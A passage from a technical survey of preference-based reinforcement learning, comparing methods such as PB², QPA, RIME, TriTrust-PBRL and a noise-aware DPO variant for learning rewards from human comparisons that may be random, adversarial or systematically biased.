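PB² does better than QPA in six of the eight rows, but worse on the open square after ten answers and in the maze after eight. Most of these differences are uncertain, because each figure comes from only five runs and in six rows the gap is smaller than the standard deviation of at least one of the two methods.

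One maze example shows how PB² can help. After the same four answers, PB² and QPA had both learned to favour the upper left, away from the best route. QPA kept producing runs there, so it kept asking about that area, and it was still stuck after 20 answers. In PB², one of the three agents found a better route by the twelfth answer. Once the user compared its runs with the other agents' runs, the shared reward model improved, and all three agents followed the new route by the sixteenth answer.

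### When reward networks agree too much

Many deep methods represent uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of reward networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same answers. Ideally, each network would act like a draw from the posterior. Training one agent on each network would then be a form of posterior sampling and would need no diversity bonus.

Driss and colleagues tested this version. In their navigation example, the separate networks learned very similar rewards, and the agents' paths overlapped much more than with the bonus. On the walking and running tasks, the ensemble performed about as well as QPA, which uses a single agent and doesn't represent uncertainty. This also suggests that PB²'s advantage doesn't come just from having three agents, since the ensemble also had three.

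False agreement among the networks also undermines rules for choosing questions other than posterior sampling. If all the networks predict the same answer to a question, the two terms of information gain are equal, so the gain is zero even if the agent has learned little about the user's preferences. EUS also stops encouraging exploration, because it can reward a challenger for possibly being much better only if some of the networks rate it much higher.

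The finding is less clear in the navigation results. On the open square, the ensemble beat QPA after four, six and eight answers, although the results varied a lot between runs. An ensemble's members may therefore still disagree in useful ways when the problem is small and there are very few answers. Driss and colleagues describe their finding as an observation rather than a proof, and it concerns only ordinary ensembles, not other ways of representing uncertainty in a neural network.

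### Chosen pairs against random pairs

Driss and colleagues point out that QPA, which they consider the state of the art, still picks its questions at random from the recent runs of one agent. In their view, this contradicts what Viappiani and Boutilier's work on preference elicitation would suggest. PB² also pairs segments at random, but it takes them from the recent runs of all three agents. Its improvement therefore comes from the behaviours available for comparison, not from choosing better among them.

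The older simulations give more support to choosing questions rather than asking them at random. Bıyık and Sadigh compared random questions with ones chosen by volume removal on six tasks, describing each run with a few hand-made features. When the agent optimised every question separately, it learned faster than with random questions on a simple linear system, but did poorly on a lunar lander and a tossing robot. They suspected the optimiser was getting stuck.

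They got more consistent results by choosing ten questions at a time from 500,000 random pairs. Their best method took the 200 highest-scoring questions, then repeatedly found the two most similar and dropped the one with the lower score until ten remained. Taking the ten highest scores directly would have produced almost the same question ten times. The method took about 4 to 6 seconds per question, compared with 79 to 189 seconds for optimising each question separately, and it needed fewer answers than random questions did. However, the simulated user never made a mistake on five of the six tasks.

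Wilson and colleagues found that choosing questions helped enormously on one task and hardly at all on another, which suggests why the evidence is mixed. Choosing helps most when useful pairs exist but are rare, and when the agent's uncertainty estimates are accurate enough to find them. Models with a few good features can meet both conditions. A deep method that draws pairs from one agent's recent runs may meet neither, because the pairs are all alike and the ensemble can't identify the useful ones.

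An agent could combine the two approaches by using PB²'s population to produce varied runs and then choosing pairs from them with EUS or information gain. Driss and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't show whether random pairing is good enough once the behaviours are varied, or whether choosing pairs carefully would further reduce the number of comparisons the user has to answer.

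## Detecting and discounting wrong answers, and errors that follow a pattern

Well-chosen questions make mistakes rarer, but some answers will still be wrong. The Bayesian methods of 2013 and 2014 allow for wrong answers in the posterior. Neural reward models lack this protection because nobody can compute an exact posterior over their thousands of weights, and the members of the ensembles used instead may agree too much, as Driss and colleagues found.

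A neural network can also memorise wrong answers. APRIL was designed on the assumption that some w would fit every answer. Similarly, a large network can often fit thousands of answers, and the usual training method pushes it to do so. If the network gives an answer the probability P, that answer pulls on the predicted margin with a strength of 1 − P. A correct answer that the network predicts with 99% probability has a pull of 0.01, while a wrong answer about an equally clear pair has a pull of 0.99, as much as 99 of those correct answers.

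Memorising takes time, however. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that networks first learn patterns that many examples share and only later fit the exceptions. Wrong answers therefore stand out at first because the network predicts them badly, and several defences make use of this period.

### The simulated users of B-Pref

Testing a defence requires a user whose mistakes are known. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) created simulated users for this purpose in *B-Pref*. Their perfect user always prefers the clip with the higher total reward, and each of the others has one fault.

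| User | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Random | Follows the Luce-Shepard model, so she errs mostly on close pairs |
| Slipping | Gives the opposite of her intended answer 10% of the time, whatever the margin |
| Short-sighted | Gives each step 10% less weight than the step after it |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if neither clip reaches a minimum reward |
| Undecided | Calls two clips equal if their rewards differ by less than a threshold |

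The short-sighted user bases at least 90% of her judgement on the last 22 steps, however long the clip is. The skipping user avoids the problem with the third answer in the e-puck trials, because the agent discards a skipped question instead of treating the two runs as equal.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and undecided users, but often did badly with the random and slipping ones. On the harder tasks, such as walking with four legs, skipped questions and ties were more useful than perfect answers. This is likely because a forced choice between two almost equal clips trains the network to predict a difference that hardly exists. Users who aren't sure should therefore be allowed not to choose.

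The slipping user, a simulated user who makes mistakes at the same rate in every round, has become the standard test for defences against noise. Tests with this user can't show whether mistakes are more common early on.

### What random flips do to a preference

Random flips make learning slower, but they don't change what the agent would eventually learn. Suppose the user would pick the first behaviour with probability p, and each answer then flips with probability ε. The agent sees her pick the first behaviour with probability

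(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If each answer is flipped with probability ε, the preference's distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. As long as ε is below one half, the preferred behaviour still wins more often than it loses, but the agent needs more answers to detect this. For close comparisons, the number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate ε | A 90% preference appears as | A 60% preference appears as | Answers needed, as a multiple |
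|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 58% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 66% | 54% | 6 |
| 40% | 58% | 52% | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |
| 60% | 42% | 48% | 25, but for the reverse order |

With a flip rate of 40%, the agent needs 25 times as many answers as it would if none were flipped, and a user who gives a few dozen answers can't supply that many. A defence that finds some of the wrong answers can reduce the number of answers needed.

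### How RIME selects answers

RIME, which Cheng and colleagues presented in 2024, adds a filter to PEBBLE. For each stored answer, it calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answer and the reward model's prediction. If the user picked one of the two clips, this divergence is −ln P, where P is the probability the model assigns to her answer. The divergence is 0.01 when P is 99%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%.

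At each training step, RIME then does the following:

1. It takes the highest loss among the answers it trusted at the last update, ρ. If ρ is 0.1, the model gave all of these answers a probability of at least 90.5%.
2. It works out the loss that a wrong answer should have. If one of the trusted answers had been the other way round, its probability would have been at most 9.5% and its loss at least 2.35. In general, this limit is −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), or about −ln ρ + ρ/2. RIME uses −ln ρ + αρ, where α is a setting between 0 and ½.
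3. It raises this threshold by β_t times the standard deviation of the losses, because unfamiliar behaviours can give even correct answers a high loss. The factor β_t decreases during training, so the filter is most lenient at the start.
4. It keeps the answers whose loss is below the threshold.
5. It reverses answers whose loss is above a second, fixed threshold. If this were 4.6, for example, RIME would reverse every answer that the model considers less than 1% probable.
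6. It leaves out the answers between the two thresholds and trains the model on the rest.

RIME repeats the test at every step, so an answer it has left out can return later.

The filter needs to be lenient early on. Before the model has learned anything, it gives every answer a probability of about 50%, so ρ is about 0.69. With α = ½, the threshold without the extra term is then 0.71, so RIME would exclude any answer with a probability below 49%. A slight random tendency in an untrained network could therefore exclude a correct answer.

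If the reward model makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, RIME reverses the correct answer and trains the model on its own error. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can accumulate, which is one reason they initialise the reward model better.

### A warm start for the first rounds

PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without asking the user anything. In each state, the agent receives an intrinsic reward equal to the logarithm of the distance from that state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited, so unfamiliar states give larger rewards. PEBBLE then keeps the policy but resets the network that predicts future rewards. The reward model starts with random weights and learns from the user's first answers. If some of these answers are wrong, errors in the reward model spread to the prediction network and then to the policy, and the agent loses much of what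 it gained by exploring.

RIME therefore trains the reward model during the exploration phase to reproduce the intrinsic reward. It subtracts the mean from the intrinsic reward, divides by three standard deviations and limits the result to just inside the range from −1 to 1, because the reward model can only produce values in that range. With this warm start, the policy, the prediction network and the reward model are consistent with one another when the first answers arrive. In tests with 30% wrong answers on a two-legged and a four-legged walker, performance dropped less and recovered faster than without the warm start.

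The warm start lets the filter compare the answers with something better than random predictions. But at that point, the reward model gives high rewards to unfamiliar states, much like the diversity term of 2011, and does not yet reflect what the user wants. If she wants a robot to stand still, her first correct answers contradict the model's predictions. RIME is less likely to exclude them because its threshold is lenient at the start.

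### RIME's results against random flips

Cheng and colleagues reported that RIME did significantly better than existing methods when the user's answers flipped at random. They tested it on six tasks, covering walking, running and robot arms.

An independent test gave less uniform results. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) compared RIME with PEBBLE on three tasks at flip rates from 10% to 40%. On the four-legged walker, RIME had the higher return at every rate, with 575 against PEBBLE's 268 at a flip rate of 10%. On the two-legged walker, PEBBLE did better at three of the four rates. RIME had the higher average return in eight of the twelve comparisons, but each average came from only five runs, whose results varied widely.

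Li and colleagues also describe TREND, a 2025 method in which each of three reward models selects answers that look correct and passes them to the other two. It copes with flip rates of up to 40%, but also needs demonstrations, which the user of a preference-based method may not be able to give.

### A trust weight for each user

When several people answer the questions, the agent can also assess each person instead of each answer. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give every user k a trust weight α_k and assume that she prefers the first behaviour with probability

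P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_k z)),

where z is the margin under a reward model that all users share. This is the Luce-Shepard model, except that its reliability parameter can be negative. A positive α_k means that the user tends to pick the better behaviour, a value near zero that she answers at random, and a negative value that she tends to pick the worse one.

A negative weight can be useful even if nobody intends to mislead the agent. If the e-puck's user had confused the sensors for "better" and "worse", every answer would have been wrong. Reversing the answers would have recovered all the information, which a filter that only discards answers would lose.

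The method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns the trust weights and the reward model together. A user's weight rises when her answers agree with the current reward model and falls when they contradict it. If she answers at random, her weight moves towards zero on average.

However, the answers can't determine the sign of the reward. If every reward and every trust weight changes sign, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. Three reliable users and one adversarial user, who always favours the worse behaviour, therefore can't be distinguished from one reliable user and three adversarial ones under the opposite reward. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward model that predicts no differences. The first training step then follows the majority, and later steps strengthen that choice.

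Their simulations confirm how much this depends on the majority. The method found the right orientation in all 200 runs with three reliable users and one adversarial one, but never with one reliable user and three adversarial ones. Starting with large random reward differences lowered the success rate for the mostly reliable group to 36%, because the method then followed whichever users agreed with the random start. Across every possible mixture of ten reliable, random and adversarial users, the method was right about 99% of the time when the reliable users outnumbered the adversarial ones.

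The method also had an advantage in robot control. When one of four users was adversarial, it succeeded about 85% of the time in a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. RIME succeeded about half as often, and PEBBLE almost never did. RIME was not designed for users who are consistently wrong, and the differences were smaller when the fourth user answered at random.

An adversarial user can be more helpful than a random one, because her answers contain information. In a test with five users and 500 answers, two users were reliable and two answered at random. When the fifth user was adversarial, a two-legged walker reached a return of 533, compared with 263 when the fifth also answered at random. If a user gave the wrong answer only some of the time, the method gave her answers little weight instead of reversing them.

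None of this helps an agent with a single user. The method divides all the trust weights by the largest absolute weight. With only one user, her weight is therefore always 1 or -1, and the method can't discount any of her answers.

### An error rate for each answer

Language models learn from comparisons too, and the usual training methods are just as vulnerable to wrong answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred text more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adds an error model to DPO. It uses the same flip formula as above but gives each answer its own ε, which a logistic function estimates from the length of the two texts, how predictable they are to the language model, and how differently the model scores them.

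The estimated error rate changes how strongly an answer affects training. If the model gives the answer a probability of p, its pull is

(1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε).

| Probability the model gives the answer | Pull, ε = 0 | Pull, ε = 10% | Pull, ε = 50% | Pull, ε = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0 | −0.01 |

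The last row shows how this prevents memorising. Allowing for a 10% error rate reduces the pull of an improbable answer from 0.99 to 0.07. When the estimated error rate is above one half, the pull becomes negative, so the model learns from the reversed answer.

Xu and colleagues flipped 40% of the answers in a dataset called UltraFeedback and used it to train Pythia-1B, a small language model. Their method then identified the preferred text in 71% of clean test pairs, compared with 54% for the best competing method. With Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, the figures were 79% and 67%. The test favoured their method because the answers to flip were chosen using the same kind of logistic function as the method uses, although they made the task harder by giving the method only the length of the texts. Without added flips, their method led by only about two percentage points on UltraFeedback, and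 a judge did not prefer the model's own texts any more often.

The method also depends on training the error model before using it to correct the language model. On a second dataset with 20% flips, Xu and colleagues got 97 to 99% accuracy with this preparation and 77 to 85% without it.

A deeper difficulty is that different combinations of preferences and error rates can produce the same answers. Suppose users choose the longer of two texts 70% of the time. They may prefer it with a probability of 70% and never slip, prefer it with a probability of 90% and slip a quarter of the time, or prefer it with a probability of only 10% and slip three quarters of the time. The formula gives 70% in all three cases. Xu and colleagues prove that the right error rates lead to the right preferences, and that training finds the right error rates if the preferences are already right. Neither proof shows that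 the method can find both when it starts with neither.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a user's errors depend on what the behaviours look like. They started with a perfect simulated user and changed 10 to 40% of her answers. In different tests, the errors affected:

- runs with similar states and actions, or with similar compressed descriptions from a neural network
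- runs that differed strongly in a feature such as the force of the robot's motors
- pairs to which the reward model gave nearly equal rewards
- combinations of the third kind of pair with one of the others

RIME tended to do worse with these errors than with random ones. At an overall error rate of 10%, its average return was lower in 20 of 24 comparisons, and across all four rates it was lower in 65 of 96. In some cases, the agent learned almost nothing. The table shows average returns for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

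| Pairs with wrong answers | RIME, 20% errors | PEBBLE, 20% errors | RIME, 40% errors | PEBBLE, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 555 | 584 | 309 | 234 |
| Similar states and actions | 568 | 539 | 270 | 231 |
| Different motor force | 594 | 534 | 114 | 135 |
| Nearly equal predicted rewards | 455 | 488 | 2 | 188 |
| Similar, with nearly equal predicted rewards | 508 | 634 | 0 | 280 |

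Li and colleagues say that methods without a filter beat RIME in most settings. They report 94% for HalfCheetah, 63% for the two-legged walker and 56% for the four-legged one, but they seem to count every case in which at least one of three other methods did better. By that measure, a method exactly as good as the other three would lose 75% of the time. Compared with PEBBLE alone, RIME had the lower average return in 30 of 84 cases with patterned errors, 18 of them on HalfCheetah. On three robot-arm tasks, RIME did worse than PEBBLE in 9 of 48 cases. PEBBLE often beat RIME, but in a majority of cases only on HalfCheetah.

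RIME's filter misses many of these errors because it flags only answers to which the reward model assigns a low probability. If the model gives one run a 52% chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.65 if the user picks that run and 0.73 if the user picks the other. Both are far below 2.35, the threshold in the earlier example, so RIME keeps either answer.

The flip formula explains why the errors that RIME keeps can do so much damage. With random errors at a rate of 20%, four out of five answers are correct for every kind of pair, so the answers still favour the correct order. When Li and colleagues targeted pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards, they reversed every answer in the least certain fifth and none elsewhere. For those pairs, ε is 1, and the model learns the opposite of what the user wants. RIME may then make matters worse. Once the model has learned the wrong order with some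 confidence, it assigns a low probability to correct answers about similar pairs, and RIME drops or reverses those answers, whereas PEBBLE keeps them.

But this simulated user is probably harsher than most real users. Under every noise model in the Bayesian work, and in the program used to test PB², a user who can't tell two behaviours apart is right half the time rather than always wrong. She also doesn't know which pairs are difficult for the agent's reward model.

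Errors can do less harm when they follow a pattern. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL, a family of models that process images and text, compare pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. The smallest version was wrong 46% of the time, yet the agent trained on its answers achieved a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when errors were random at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes concerned pictures in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle. Similarly, a user who guessed only when two options were almost equal, and did so for 90% of pairs, would be wrong about 45% of the time but still rank every clear case correctly. On a harder task, moving a football into a goal, the agent did not learn to succeed with any of the models.

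An agent that knows the pattern of the errors can discount the answers most likely to be wrong. When the errors were in comparisons of similar runs, Li and colleagues improved on RIME by leaving out the answers about the most similar pairs. This requires knowing what kind of mistakes the user makes, and their best results also required knowing how many. The ridge model has a comparable effect for near ties.

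### When the errors agree with each other

Errors that look like a preference are the hardest to detect. Suppose a user wants a walking robot to go as far as possible, so the true utility of a run is its distance in metres. But high steps impress her, and she answers as if every 10 centimetres of step height were worth another metre. Run A covers 10 metres with steps 5 centimetres high, and run B covers 9 metres with steps 20 centimetres high. A is better by 1 metre, but she scores A at 10.5 and B at 11, so she picks B.

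She will give the same kind of answer every time. Under the Luce-Shepard model with γ = 1, her choice has a probability of 27% if only distance counts and 62% if step height counts as well. Ten such answers shift the odds against the true weights by a factor of about 4,400. Further answers help the agent recover the correct order when the errors are random flips, but here they make it more certain of the wrong order.

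None of the defences above would detect this bias. The reward model can predict her answers well, so RIME would not remove them, and her consistency makes her look competent, as Akrour and colleagues warned. Adding users helps only if they don't share the bias. If most of them are impressed by high steps, a trust weight lowers the influence of the one who judges by distance alone.

A bias in the user's answers does less harm if the agent's features can't express it. If the agent has no measure of step height, and height is unrelated to the features it does have, her wrong answers look like random mistakes and partly cancel out. Adding features lets the agent learn more of what the user wants, but also more of her bias.

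### When most human answers contradict the task reward

Human error rates are hard to measure because nobody can observe a person's utility directly. Researchers can instead compare people's answers with the reward function that a designer wrote for the task. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, did this for two sets of human comparisons of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The answers contradicted the task reward 60% of the time in one set and 55% in the other.

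Agents that learned from these flips didn't do the opposite of the task, as they should have if the flips were random. Yang and colleagues use a similarity-based method, which describes each clip by a vector and searches for a target vector that resembles the winning clips more than the losing ones. Their policies scored about 70 and 89 on the two datasets. DPPO, an earlier method, scored about 76 and 75, although another, LiRE, scored only 4.5 and 14.

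The errors may have been concentrated on near ties, as they were for the pole on the cart. The agent may also have learned much of the task from sources other than the answers. For the pen tasks, Yang and colleagues also rewarded the policy for imitating the actions in its dataset, so a policy could do fairly well even with useless answers if those actions were good. Finally, people may have judged the clips by something that the task reward doesn't measure.

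Yang and colleagues treat the contradictions as noise and conclude that the quality of the human answers limits their method. To support this, they randomly flipped answers in tests with a four-legged walking robot, and performance dropped as the flip rate approached 50%. But this doesn't show that the human contradictions were random.

The task reward is a designer's formula, not the user's own utility. A person watching a short clip may reasonably care about something else, such as whether the hand looks in control of the pen. The figures of 55% and 60% therefore measure disagreement with the designer, and we can't tell from them how many answers were mistakes.

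Asking people about the same pairs again would help distinguish these cases. If each answer independently had a 60% chance of contradicting the task reward, a person's two answers to the same question would agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If people were consistently judging by a different standard, their answers would agree almost every time. That agreement wouldn't show whether the standard was what they really wanted or a bias like the one for high steps.
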